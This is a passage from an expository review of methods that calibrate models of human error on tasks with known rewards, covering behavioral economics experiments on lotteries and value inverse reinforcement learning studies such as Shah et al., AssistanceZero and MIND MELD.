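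Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, tested the mechanism with a card of this kind. *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* (2014) reports that 83% of their participants named a price more than 5 cents from $2. With feedback and repetition, 69% still did. The prices tended to be too high, and they depended on the top of the range from which the experimenters drew a price.

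Someone who understood the rule would ignore that range. But someone who expected to receive the price they named, as in an ordinary sale, would ask for more than $2, and even more if high draws were possible. Cason and Plott attribute the errors to people misunderstanding the task, and conclude that economists should not infer preferences directly from choices.

Their target was the endowment effect, in which people ask more to give up an object, such as a mug, than others will pay to get it. Many economists attribute this gap to preferences, but if people overprice a $2 card, they may overprice mugs for the same reason.

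Correcting for the mistake is harder than finding it. Suppose someone asks $3 for the $2 card and $6 for a mug. A researcher could subtract the extra dollar and value the mug at $5, or divide by 1.5 and value it at $4. Either correction could be wrong, because the overpricing depends on the range of possible draws, which may differ for the mug. A β fitted to the card prices would not remove the upward bias, because it would only describe how widely the prices scatter.

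A researcher can instead use the known value to screen participants. *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* reports an experiment with a price-list version of BDM, in which participants also valued a known sum of money and calculated what their choices would earn. The endowment effect persisted among those who did both correctly, so misconceptions are unlikely to fully explain it, though they can distort measured preferences.

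### An error rate for each problem

Economists cannot tell from how people price a card how much error to expect when they choose between lotteries. A lottery here is a set of prizes, each with a probability, and economists use people's choices between lotteries to infer how much they dislike risk. Such a choice usually has no right answer, since a cautious person can reasonably turn down a gamble that pays more on average.

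In *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, Enke and Shubatt (2023) ask people a question with a right answer, which is which lottery has the highest expected value (the average of its prizes weighted by their probabilities). They measure how often people get it wrong, look for features of the problems that predict these errors, and combine the features into a weighted average. This complexity index predicts, for any set of lotteries, the error rate of someone trying to find the highest expected value. Enke describes a companion index of subjective complexity, which predicts how unsure people are of their answers.

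The most important feature in the index is how different the lotteries are beyond the difference in their expected values. Let F_A(x) be the probability that lottery A pays x or less. The excess dissimilarity of A and B is

∫ |F_A(x) − F_B(x)| dx − |EV(A) − EV(B)|,

where EV is expected value. Compare $10 for certain with $12 for certain. The area between the two curves is 2 and the expected values differ by 2, so the excess is zero. Now compare $10 for certain with a coin flip for $24 or nothing. The expected values still differ by $2, but the area is 12 and the excess is 10. To see that the coin flip is worth more on average, a person has to weigh a large possible gain against a large possible shortfall.

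With a single β, the Boltzmann formula predicts the same error rate for both pairs, because the options differ by $2 in each. The index allows the error rates to differ. If the options differ by $1, a predicted error rate of 20% from the index corresponds to β = 1.39, and one of 40% to β = 0.41.

Enke and Shubatt apply the finished index to about one million decisions in 11,000 other problems, where people chose whichever lottery they liked. This is the closest economic parallel to freezing, because the researchers measure error on a task with right answers and then use that measure to interpret choices without right answers. But the frozen index describes the problem rather than the person, so two people facing the same pair of lotteries get the same index even if one is much more careful than the other.

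A hypothetical example shows how such a measure can change an estimated preference. Suppose a person is indifferent to risk but chooses more noisily on complex problems, with β = 0.5 per dollar compared with β = 2 on simple ones. On a complex problem where the gamble is worth $1 more than the sure amount, this person takes the gamble 62% of the time. An economist who assumes β = 2 throughout will infer that the person values the gamble at only 25 cents more, and will attribute the other 75 cents to risk aversion. If the sure amount were worth more, the same mistake would make the person look fond of risk. Across a whole dataset, the person will therefore look risk-averse if the gambles usually have the higher expected value.

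Enke and Shubatt find that complexity makes choices substantially noisier, and that this noise can produce spurious risk aversion of this sort. Accounting for complexity makes their models fit the data much better, and complexity explains more of the estimated choice errors than closeness to indifference does. This is a problem for the Boltzmann formula with one β, in which a person errs more on one problem than on another only because they are closer to indifference. Enke reports that complexity also biases choices systematically, pulling them toward people's prior, meaning what they would expect before studying the particular lotteries.

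The method assumes that if people struggle to tell which lottery in a problem has the higher expected value, they also struggle to tell which one they prefer. The better fit is good evidence that the index identifies the noisy choices. It is weaker evidence that the corrected preferences are right, because someone who dislikes risk may avoid a complicated gamble for both its risk and its complexity, and the choice doesn't show how much each mattered.

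### Lotteries without the risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, built a calibration task that looks almost exactly like the target task. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes. In one set, for example, 90 boxes held $25 each and 10 held nothing. In the lottery version, Oprea paid the contents of one box opened at random, which is a 90% chance of $25. In the "deterministic mirror", Oprea paid the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50 for certain. A taste for safety or risk can justify many valuations of the lottery, but the mirror contains no risk, so any valuation other than $22.50 is an error.

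The main experiment had 184 participants from Prolific, an online recruitment service. Each valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors, with the two blocks in random order. For most tasks they used a price list, a table where each row offers a choice between the boxes and a sum of money that rises by a dollar per row. The row at which a person switches from the boxes to the money gives their valuation.

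For lotteries, Oprea found the usual results. People overvalued small chances of a gain and undervalued large ones, and did the opposite with losses. This "fourfold pattern" is central to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. The participants also showed loss aversion, giving losses 1.5 to nearly 2 times the weight of gains.

The fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was about 80% as strong. Participants who showed these patterns strongly in mirrors also tended to show them strongly in lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62. If the patterns came from feelings about risk, participants should show them in lotteries but not in mirrors, and only 14% did. Oprea concludes that the patterns are largely mistakes people make because the value of a lottery is hard to work out, and that policymakers should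 not treat them as preferences.

If this is right, a system that infers preferences from such valuations should correct for it. Suppose someone values a 10% chance of $25 at $6, when its expected value is $2.50. They seem willing to pay an extra $3.50 for the risk. If the same person values the mirror at $5.50, then $3 of the $3.50 is probably error, and only the remaining 50 cents reflects a liking for risk.

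The way people stated their values also made a large difference. In Oprea's experiment, replacing price lists with BDM changed valuations about four times as much as removing the risk from the lottery did. The switch to BDM had nearly the same effect on valuations of lotteries and mirrors.

### Did people know there was no risk?

In a February 2025 working paper, *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and two colleagues reanalyzed the data from Oprea's experiments and attributed the results to confusion. Participants had answered four multiple-choice questions about how lotteries paid just before valuing them, and four about mirrors just before valuing those. Seventy-five percent of participants got at least one of the eight questions wrong. The other 25% largely valued mirrors at their expected value and lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

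Simonsohn reported on the blog Data Colada that 21% of participants in Oprea's experiments gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of it. In earlier experiments, about 3% did. Some participants probably mistook the mirrors for lotteries. Others may have answered more or less at random, and random answers on a price list look like the fourfold pattern.

For example, suppose the list runs from $0 to $25, 70% of people value every mirror correctly, and 30% switch at a random row, so that their answers average $12.50. The mean valuation is then $5.50 for the mirror with 10 full boxes, which is worth $2.50, and $19.50 for the mirror with 90 full boxes, which is worth $22.50. The median valuations are still correct, but the means make the group appear to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, although nobody in it does. If the same 30%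 also answer at random for lotteries, they will make large errors in both tasks, which will produce a correlation between the two.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) objects that the critics' result depends on their use of the median. Among the people who made no errors on the questions, the mean mirror valuations still differ from expected value in the direction of the classic patterns, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries is about as strong as before. About three-quarters of all deviations are in that direction, which Oprea takes as evidence of a systematic bias.

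None of this rules out random answers, however. In the calculation above, the mean is biased but the median is exact. On a list from $0 to $25, a random answer is too high 90% of the time for a 10% chance of $25 and 75% of the time for a 25% chance, so random answers should produce a clear majority in the predicted direction. Data Colada also reports that 12.4% of people who made no errors on the questions still gave incoherent valuations, so some careless answers evidently remained in that group.

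Oprea has a better argument, which is that he thinks mistakes on the questions mostly reflect a lack of effort. The questions were meant to teach, and participants who answered wrongly had to try again until they were right. The share of people making mistakes about mirrors fell by more than half as they went through the questions, and only 46% of those mistakes fit the belief that a mirror is a lottery. People who made more mistakes deviated further from expected value in mirrors, but also in lotteries, to a similar degree. Mistaking a mirror for a lottery could explain the larger deviations in mirrors but not those in lotteries.

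Oprea also denies having claimed that lotteries and mirrors are equivalent, or that the error rate in one measures the error rate in the other. Oprea bases the argument on the shape of the errors and on the correlation between people's errors in the two tasks. In a shorter response to the blog, Oprea adds that the paper does not reject prospect theory, which economists have always used to describe behavior without agreeing on what causes it.

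### Checking comprehension choice by choice

The original data cannot fully settle the matter, because nobody asked the participants what they believed as they valued each mirror. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) did ask this in the main experiment of several new ones reported in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*. Its 999 participants made choices instead of stating values. In a typical risky problem, they chose between a sure amount and a bag of colored tickets that gave a probability p of winning $30. In the riskless version, the bag paid p × $30 whichever ticket was drawn. The sure amount was a dollar more than the bag's average payment in half the problems and a dollar less in the rest, so someone who always took the higher average would choose the sure amount 50% of the time.

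Some participants filled in a table before each choice, listing each option's possible payoffs and their probabilities. Others filled in the tables only after making all their choices. Bernheim and colleagues also ran experiments in which they prominently reminded participants that the riskless tasks involved no risk. One of these followed Oprea's design and showed identical displays for both kinds of task. The table below gives the share of choices that went to the sure amount.

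| Version of the experiment | Risky task | Riskless task |
|---|---|---|
| Tables after all choices | 76% | 64% |
| Tables before each choice | 74% | 55% |
| Reminder, no tables | 77% | 56% |
| Identical displays, no reminder | 78% | 60% |
| Identical displays with reminder | 76% | 53% |

Making it clearer that the riskless tasks involved no risk hardly changed choices in the risky tasks, but it brought how often participants chose the sure amount in the riskless tasks close to 50%. Participants mistook a riskless task for a risky one in 12% of cases. When they did, they chose the sure amount 71% of the time, compared with 53% when they did not. This is strong evidence that much of the apparent risk aversion in riskless tasks comes from people who think the tasks are risky.

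People still made many errors in the riskless tasks. With identical displays and a reminder, they took the smaller payment 27% of the time, though their errors no longer favored the sure amount much. The experiments also don't establish how many risky choices are mistakes. Bernheim and colleagues tested a general reluctance to take small gambles and a related effect of scaling down probabilities, whereas Oprea studied valuations, including valuations of losses. Evidence from simple choices between mirrors is mixed. According to Data Colada, an experiment by George Wu, one of the four critics, found that people treated lotteries and mirrors very differently, while Oprea cites one by Ferdinand Vieider in which people treated them almost identically.

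Bernheim and colleagues also test Oprea's claim that mistakes on the comprehension questions reflect low effort. If careless people used the same shortcuts everywhere, they should also show more risk aversion in the risky tasks, but they showed slightly less. In the experiment with identical displays, people who made mistakes on the questions chose the sure amount in 75% of risky problems, compared with 81% for people who made none.

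This seems to contradict Oprea's data, in which careless participants deviated more in lotteries, but the answer format may explain the difference. A random answer on a price list lands near the middle and exaggerates the fourfold pattern, whereas random choices between two options pull the share choosing each toward 50%, which makes people look less risk-averse. Careless answering could therefore produce both results. If so, Oprea is right that the mistakes partly measure effort, but low effort need not involve a shortcut resembling prospect theory.

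### Misreading the calibration task

For calibration, the source of an error matters as much as its size. Suppose a person who dislikes risk values a 90% chance of $25 at $19, and also values the mirror at $19 because they mistake it for another lottery. A researcher who treats the $3.50 shortfall on the mirror as error, and adds the same amount to the lottery valuation, will wrongly conclude that the person doesn't mind risk. An assistant that acted on the corrected estimate might then buy the gamble for $22, which is $3 more than the person's original, accurate valuation.

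Misreading the task also distorts estimates of β. When participants in Bernheim and colleagues' experiment mistook a riskless task for a risky one, they chose the smaller payment 35% of the time, compared with 7% otherwise. For a fixed difference between the options, these error rates imply values of β that differ by a factor of about four. If a researcher fixed β at the lower value and the person understood the target task, every inferred difference in reward would be about four times too large.

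Dropping everyone who fails a comprehension test is a flawed remedy. If Oprea is even partly right about effort, some of those people will be just as careless on the target task, so dropping them removes errors that the calibration was supposed to measure. We can't infer much about the other three-quarters of a sample from the β of the attentive quarter.

Checking comprehension at every choice is more precise, because the researcher can discard only the tasks a person misread. But it doesn't account for every error, since about a quarter of the wrong choices in the riskless tasks came from people who had filled in the table correctly. Some of them may have distrusted their own arithmetic and taken the option that needed none. The check also changes people's behavior. They chose the smaller payment in 24% of riskless tasks when the tables came at the end, and in 11% when they filled in a table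 before each choice. For a fixed difference in reward, the 11% rate implies a β about 1.8 times as high as the 24% rate does, which would be too high for a target task that people face without filling in a table first.

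## Learning a whole planning process from tasks with known rewards

An error rate, even one measured separately for each kind of problem, doesn't show which way a person tends to go wrong. In an example from Shah and colleagues, a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. An observer who treats every mistake as noise can't tell whether the student underestimated the work or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An observer who assumes the student is short-sighted may conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. An assistant that reached this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy rewriting it.

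Nobody has a complete list of people's biases, so Shah and colleagues replaced β with a neural network that learns the whole planner.

### A network that plans

The network is based on value iteration, a standard method of planning. On a grid, value iteration starts by giving each square a rough value. It then goes over the grid repeatedly, each time updating every square by the rule

V(s) ← max over a of [r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)].

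Here a is a move, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the move leads from square s to square s′, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The first round raises the value of squares next to a reward, the second raises the value of squares two steps away, and so on. Once the values settle, the best move from any square is the one with the highest value inside the brackets.

A value iteration network turns each round of value iteration into a layer of a neural network. Each layer combines the values of neighboring squares using adjustable weights, then keeps the result for the best move. Training sets these weights, whereas in ordinary value iteration a programmer fills in the true probabilities T. The network can therefore learn to plan as if the world worked differently. For example, if the demonstrator ignores the risk of slipping sideways, training can produce weights that leave it out.

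The network returns the policy f_θ(w, r) for grid w and reward function r, where θ is the set of all its weights. Algorithm 1 has four steps.

1. Collect the demonstrator's policies π₁, π₂, … on grids w₁, w₂, … with known reward functions r₁, r₂, …
2. Find the weights θ̂ that minimize Σ L(f_θ(wᵢ, rᵢ), πᵢ), where L is a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the demonstrator's actions.
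3. Freeze θ̂.
4. For a grid w with an unknown reward function and an observed policy π, find the reward function r̂ that minimizes L(f_θ̂(w, r), π).

Steps 2 and 4 both use gradient descent, which calculates how the penalty would change if each adjustable number changed slightly, then moves all the numbers a little in the direction that lowers the penalty. Step 2 adjusts the network's weights, and step 4 adjusts the rewards on the squares until the frozen planner reproduces the demonstrator's behavior.

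Algorithm 1 assumes that the demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments. The experiments guaranteed this by using the same program to produce the demonstrations on both sets of grids. They therefore show how well the method works when the assumption holds, but not how often it holds for people.

### Twelve simulated demonstrators

Shah and colleagues generated random 14×14 grids with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. Moves sometimes failed and sent the demonstrator sideways. Algorithm 1 trained its planner on 7,000 policies with known rewards and inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. They averaged the results over 10 random seeds.

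All the demonstrators were programs. One planned optimally and five had a bias:

- The naive discounter overvalues immediate rewards without foreseeing that it will do so later, so it sets out for a large reward and stops at a smaller one on the way.
- The sophisticated discounter foresees the temptation and takes a longer, riskier route around it.
- The myopic demonstrator plans only a few steps ahead.
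- The overconfident demonstrator overestimates the chance that a move will go as intended, so it walks close to penalties.
- The underconfident demonstrator underestimates that chance and takes long detours.

Each of the six also had a noisy version, which chose actions by the Boltzmann formula using its own, possibly distorted, values.

To score a method, the researchers planned optimally for the inferred reward function and measured what percentage of the attainable true reward this plan earned. A score of 90% means a regret of 10% of the attainable reward. For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate an optimal agent or an unbiased Boltzmann agent, then used it to infer rewards from all twelve demonstrators. They also tried an exact planner, described below. Each cell in the table gives the score for the demonstrator without noise, followed by the score for its noisy version.

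| Demonstrator | Network, assumes optimal | Network, assumes Boltzmann | Algorithm 1 | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 87.3 / 8.5 | 73.9 / 90.7 | 86.9 / 91.4 | 98.1 / 8.7 |
| Naive discounter | 86.4 / 52.8 | 74.4 / 77.3 | 91.1 / 98.5 | 96.1 / 47.7 |
| Sophisticated discounter | 87.5 / 51.5 | 77.1 / 74.5 | 91.8 / 98.8 | 96.7 / 48.0 |
| Myopic | 82.8 / 77.7 | 77.0 / 90.8 | 81.0 / 95.6 | 87.5 / 83.4 |
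| Overconfident | 87.5 / 7.0 | 70.7 / 84.1 | 82.1 / 79.2 | 97.5 / 8.7 |
| Underconfident | 88.0 / 86.7 | 74.7 / 91.3 | 86.7 / 91.2 | 98.9 / 92.1 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 71.9 |

Algorithm 1 did best on average, but much of its advantage comes from learning whether the demonstrator is noisy. For the six demonstrators without noise, Algorithm 1 and the assumption of optimality both averaged 86.6%. Using the calibration tasks only to find out which demonstrators were noisy, then assuming Boltzmann behavior for those and optimal behavior for the rest, would have averaged 85.7%. That is 6 points better than assuming Boltzmann behavior for every demonstrator, compared with 9.8 points better for Algorithm 1.

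Nearly all of the remaining gain comes from the noisy discounters. Algorithm 1 scored 98.5% for the naive one and 98.8% for the sophisticated one, compared with 77.3% and 74.5% under the Boltzmann assumption. On the other ten demonstrators, its gains and losses against the simple rule roughly cancel, so measuring noise would have done about as well as learning a whole planner. The largest loss among the noisy demonstrators was for the overconfident one, where Algorithm 1 scored 79.2% and the simple rule 84.1%, but each figure has a margin of 2.3 points, so the difference could be chance.

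The scoring may also have hidden some of the harm from wrong assumptions. Shah and colleagues suggest that a method can score well just by identifying the best square, since an optimal plan is to go there and stay. Most of the biased demonstrators that act without noise eventually reach that square, so even a method that ignores their biases can find it. On a task that required trade-offs between several rewards, scoring well would depend more on getting the sizes of the rewards right.

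### The cost of a learned planner

A neural network only approximates planning. To measure how much this approximation reduces reward, Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact planner, a version of value iteration smoothed to make it differentiable. For the optimal demonstrator, the exact planner obtained 98.1% of the attainable reward and Algorithm 1 obtained 86.9%.

The exact planner also beat Algorithm 1 for all five biased demonstrators without noise, even though it did not account for their biases. For the overconfident demonstrator, it scored 97.5% and Algorithm 1 scored 82.1%. In these cases, the network's approximation lowered scores more than a wrong assumption about the demonstrator did.

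The exact planner often failed badly with noisy demonstrators, scoring 8.7% for both the unbiased and the overconfident ones. It averaged 71.9% over all twelve demonstrators, well below Algorithm 1. Shah and colleagues write in their abstract that the approximation loss dwarfs the benefit of learning biases, which is a stronger claim than these averages support. They don't report results for an exact planner with its noise fitted to each demonstrator on the calibration tasks. Such a planner would have been a fairer comparison, and it might have combined the accuracy of exact planning with much of Algorithm 1's robustness.

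Part of the approximation loss may come from the network's size. It had only ten rounds of value iteration, and a route around walls can take more than ten moves. *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) attributes these networks' poor performance on large mazes to too few rounds and an overly simple internal model of the maze. The paper's improved network has up to 5,000 layers and can handle mazes of 100×100 squares. This is progress on planning well, but reproducing the way a particular person plans badly is a different task, and a deeper network also has more ways to fit the same demonstrations.

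### Assuming competence instead of measuring it

Shah and colleagues also tested Algorithm 2, which doesn't require knowing any of the demonstrator's rewards. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent and uses the network to initially estimate the demonstrator's rewards. It then jointly estimates the planner and the rewards by adjusting both to fit the demonstrator's behavior.

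One version adjusted the planner and the rewards together and averaged 86.4%, while the other alternated between them and averaged 85.0%. Shah and colleagues call the first version standard, but for the optimal demonstrator they quote the second version's 86.2% instead of the first's 88.5%. The choice affects the comparison with Algorithm 1, which the first version beat for six of the twelve demonstrators, mostly by small margins, and the second beat for only two.

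Algorithm 2 could do this well without known rewards because it started with an optimal planner, and most of the demonstrators were close to optimal. The planner therefore needed only small corrections, whereas Algorithm 1 had to learn from its 7,000 examples both how to plan and how the demonstrator's planning went wrong. The assumption of near-optimality was least accurate, and helped least, for the noisy naive discounter, where the first version of Algorithm 2 scored 75.8%, about 23 points below Algorithm 1. An obvious combination, which neither algorithm uses, would be to start from an optimal planner and then correct it on tasks with known rewards.

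Without the optimal starting point, the two versions earned 2.6% and −3.9% of the attainable reward, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect.

This failure would have been hard to notice from behavior alone. The researchers kept each grid's rewards, moved its walls, and tested how well each method's inferred planner and rewards predicted the demonstrator's new actions. For the optimal demonstrator, the version that earned 2.6% of the reward predicted 72.4% of the actions, more than any other method, so a researcher choosing by predictive accuracy would have chosen it. Algorithm 1 predicted 62.0%, and the exact planner, which earned 98.1% of the reward, predicted only 25.7%. All these figures are lowered by the fact that several moves are often equally good.

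### Planners with fewer things to learn

A person could not realistically supply the data that Algorithm 1 used. At least half the squares on each grid were open, and a full policy includes a choice for each open square, so 7,000 policies contain at least 686,000 choices. At one choice per second, a person would need at least 190 hours. Later researchers have mostly reduced this burden by fixing the planner's general form and learning only a few things about it, an approach that had already appeared the year before Algorithm 1.

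In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) assume that people choose sensibly given what they believe the controls do. They learn those beliefs from tasks with known rewards, then use them to infer what a person wants on new tasks. In simulation, this worked much better than fitting beliefs and rewards together. When 12 people played a spacecraft-landing game, they steered as if the game ran more slowly than it did. They crashed less often when software changed their inputs to produce the effects they seemed to expect.

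People may also understand the controls but stop thinking too soon. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) model an agent that searches through possible plans for a limited number of steps, and infer that limit jointly with the agent's goals (*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*). In simulated mazes, their model predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model, but the comparison favors their model because they used it to generate the agents' behavior. On data from people playing chess and a game about describing colors, their approach matched or outperformed Boltzmann models. The inferred limits were related to players' skill, which suggests that they measure something real about a person. They were also related to task difficulty, so a limit measured on easy tasks might not hold on hard ones.

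Fitting a structured planner can take little data. In addition to their grid experiments, Banerjee and colleagues simulated 215 drivers in road scenes from Waymo, a self-driving car company. From about 12 minutes of driving per simulated driver, they recovered three biases in what each driver paid attention to, such as how much the driver noticed vehicles heading in a different direction. However, they knew the planner's exact form because they had written it.

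Banerjee and colleagues also tested what happens when the assumed planner is wrong. In one grid scene, a driver who tended to overlook ice drove over two icy patches about equally often. They fitted a conventional model that could explain this with random errors, a different discount rate or a liking for ice, but no combination of these could reproduce the effect of overlooking ice. The best fit drove more erratically than the original driver, sometimes failed to reach its destination, and mostly avoided the second patch.

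*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* takes a less restrictive approach, treating a person's errors as connected instead of drawing a new random error at every step. It starts with a probability for each whole policy a person might follow, giving better policies more weight, and updates these probabilities from the person's actions during a single episode. After someone goes the long way around once, the predicted probability that they will do so again rises. The method predicted people's behavior about as well as models trained to imitate people, with far less human data.

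### From behavior straight to rewards

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) also use tasks with known rewards, but without a planner. They train a network to infer the reward function directly from behavior, so they don't need a second step to search for rewards that make a planner's output match the behavior.

They reran the 2019 grid experiment with 30 trials and the same total of 7,000 examples with known rewards, using 5,000 for training and 2,000 to check progress. Their network matched or beat Algorithm 1 for all twelve demonstrators and came close to the maximum for each. They think Algorithm 1 does worse because it must first approximate the demonstrator and then use that imperfect approximation to search for rewards. The demonstrations evidently contained enough information to infer the rewards almost perfectly, even with a very flexible learning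 method, and Algorithm 1 was losing some of it.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, given enough data and a suitable network, their method converges on the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by how probable each is given the behavior. An assistant that plans for this average earns the highest expected reward. The proof requires the behavior and rewards in training to come from the same distribution as those in later tasks. This is a stronger condition than requiring the person to plan the same way in training and later tasks.

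For example, suppose that option A is better than B by one point in half of the calibration tasks and worse by one point in the other half, and that the person picks the better option 80% of the time. A direct network trained on this data will learn that when the person picks A, A is better by 0.6 points on average. Now suppose that A is better in only one target task out of ten. When the person picks A in these tasks, it is probably a mistake, and B is better by 0.38 points on average. A researcher with a frozen β or planner can get this answer by changing P(r), the prior probability of each reward function. The direct network learned the old P(r) together with the person's errors, so it will still return 0.6 in favor of A.

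The direct approach also works on behavior that no planner would produce in pursuit of the reward. In simulated robot tasks, Schwarzer and colleagues used demonstrations in which the arm only gestured toward the place where an object should go, without picking it up. A score of 0 meant that the object was as far from the goal as when it started, and 1 meant that it was at the goal. A robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true rewards. Standard imitation methods scored zero or below. Programs generated the demonstrations, and the main experiments used 1,280 training tasks. On a harder set of demonstrations for the same job, cutting the training tasks to 80 lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.50.

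Inferred rewards can also be wrong in places the training data did not cover, and a robot that maximizes them may exploit those errors. In the same experiment with 80 tasks, a variant that inferred the goal's location instead of a reward function scored 0.76. That variant requires knowing in advance that a location is enough to describe the task, which is often unrealistic.

A learned inverse model can be much less accurate than an exact one that uses the correct model of the agent's behavior. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) compares networks that infer where an agent is going with a Bayesian model that is given the agent's true movement model. Given the agent's whole path, the Bayesian model identified the goal 93.1% of the time and the main learned model 55.56%. When about half the path was visible, the learned model did slightly better than the Bayesian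 one because it had learned which goals were likely in that context. The 93.1% is a ceiling, since researchers don't have the true movement model for a real person.

### Learning from people who build houses

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) applied the calibrate-and-freeze approach to real people. They recorded five people building assigned houses in a simplified version of the block-building game Minecraft, for 18 episodes in total. Each person could see a transparent blueprint of the house, so the researchers knew the goal. They used the recordings to develop models of how people build. They then froze a model and trained an assistant to help it build houses without seeing the blueprints. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

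The researchers compared eight human models. Two learned to earn reward, which here meant placing or removing the right blocks, and one of these approximated Boltzmann behavior. Three learned to imitate the recordings. The last three combined imitation with a search for actions that earn reward. The table shows four of the models. Where a model had more than one version, the table uses the one trained on all the recordings. Prediction error is the average penalty for giving low probability to the action a person took while building alone, so lower is better.

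| Human model | Prediction error | House built after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, roughly Boltzmann | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Reward, with search | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| People | – | 42% | 95% |

The reward-based models were too competent and predicted people's actions poorly. Imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated, so it built more slowly than people. Combining the two gave nearly the same accuracy as imitation and a realistic pace. The combined model falls between a flexible learned planner and an exact one, because it learns people's habits from the recordings and uses search for the competence it can't learn from 18 episodes.

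The combined model has a setting for how closely it keeps to imitation when it searches for reward. Laidlaw and colleagues chose its value partly by comparing the model's pace with people's. In five minutes, the model built 60% of the house at a setting of 10, 44% at 30, and 36% at 50, while people built 42%. Like β, this single number governs how effectively the model pursues reward. The researchers could tune it this way because they knew which house each person was trying to build.

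Once frozen, the human model could also generate as much training data as the assistant needed. The assistant's network learned to predict the blueprint from the simulated builder's actions, much as Schwarzer and colleagues' network learns to predict rewards. The only human data used to produce this training data came from the 18 episodes. Any systematic error in the human model would carry over into all the simulated data.

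In simulation, assistants trained with the combined models generally helped the most, even with human models they had not trained with. Assistants trained with the reward-based models did worst. The researchers then tested an assistant trained with the combined model in the table by having it help 16 people build houses it had not seen in training. It significantly reduced the number of blocks the participants had to place or break. The participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper.

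This study provides better evidence about people than any of the grid experiments, and it shows that a frozen human model can still work on new goals within the same activity. It doesn't establish which human model works best with real people, because the participants tried an assistant based on only one model. The study also measured how much the assistant helped, which depends on both how well it builds and how accurately it infers the goal.

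The participants built the same house five times, and the researchers varied the order of the conditions because people might get faster with practice. A frozen model does not allow for such improvement. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) instead treats the person as still learning, and updates its estimate of the reward function at each step as the person's behavior changes. An assistant with a frozen model calibrated on someone's first few houses would keep treating oddly placed blocks as mistakes, even after the builder had become skilled enough to place them that way deliberately.

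## Correcting people's driving feedback after a calibration phase

Laidlaw and colleagues used recordings of five people to model how people build. A pooled model like this can't capture that one user reacts late and another overreacts, and few users would sit through enough calibration to train a model of their own. In *MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues (2022) instead trained a neural network on many people's errors, froze it, and then fitted only a short list of numbers, the personal vector, to each new person. Their study had 118 participants.

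The participants taught a simulated car to drive to a large orange ball without hitting obstacles. They used DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), in which the car drives itself while the person turns a steering wheel to show what it should be doing. Each wheel position becomes a label for the car's situation at that moment. After each run, the car retrains on all the labels so far and tries again. In the more obvious method, behavioral cloning, the person drives and the car learns to copy them. A car trained that way makes small mistakes that take it to places where its teacher never drove, and it has no examples of how to recover. DAgger avoids this problem by collecting labels for the situations the car gets into when it drives itself.

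DAgger does well with expert labels, but most people aren't experts. The wheel doesn't affect the car during a run, which may be partly why people turn it too far or too late. Schrum's (2023) thesis, *Data-Driven Personalization Techniques to Account for Heterogeneity in Human-Machine Interaction*, describes the work in more detail and gives examples. One participant turned the wheel 34 degrees too far on average, and 0.86 seconds late. Another turned it 127 degrees too far and a second early.

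MIND MELD corrects such labels before the car learns from them. It does not infer a reward function, but like the methods that do, it assumes that errors measured on tasks with a known goal will recur on other tasks.

### One network, many vectors

The procedure has five steps.

1. The researchers prerecord sixteen runs, some successful and some not. Participants believe that the car is driving itself. The first four runs are only for practice.
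2. At each moment of a run, a path planner finds a short route from the car to the ball that avoids the obstacles, and a controller computes the wheel angle that best follows it. This angle is the ideal label.
3. A group of 76 people turn the wheel to correct the car on these runs. The network learns to predict how far each person's labels are from the ideal ones, and learns a vector for each person at the same time.
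4. The researchers freeze the network. Each of 42 new people completes the same runs, and the fitting procedure adjusts only that person's vector, starting from the average of the first 76.
5. The new person teaches the car a different course, and the frozen network uses their vector to correct their labels.

Let a be the person's label at some moment, o the ideal label and w the person's vector. One part of the network summarizes the wheel positions shortly before and after that moment. Another part combines this summary with w to predict the difference d = o − a. The corrected label is a + d̂, where d̂ is the prediction. Because the network uses later wheel positions, it can move a late turn back to where it should have started. Those positions are available because the car retrains only after the run is over.

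The last part of the network estimates the vector from the summary and the predicted correction. Training minimizes

L = ‖ŵ − w‖² + λ‖d̂ − d‖²,

where ŵ is the estimated vector and λ sets the balance between the two terms. With the second term alone, the network could ignore w and correct everyone in the same way. The first term encourages corrections that differ between people, since otherwise they would contain no information about w.

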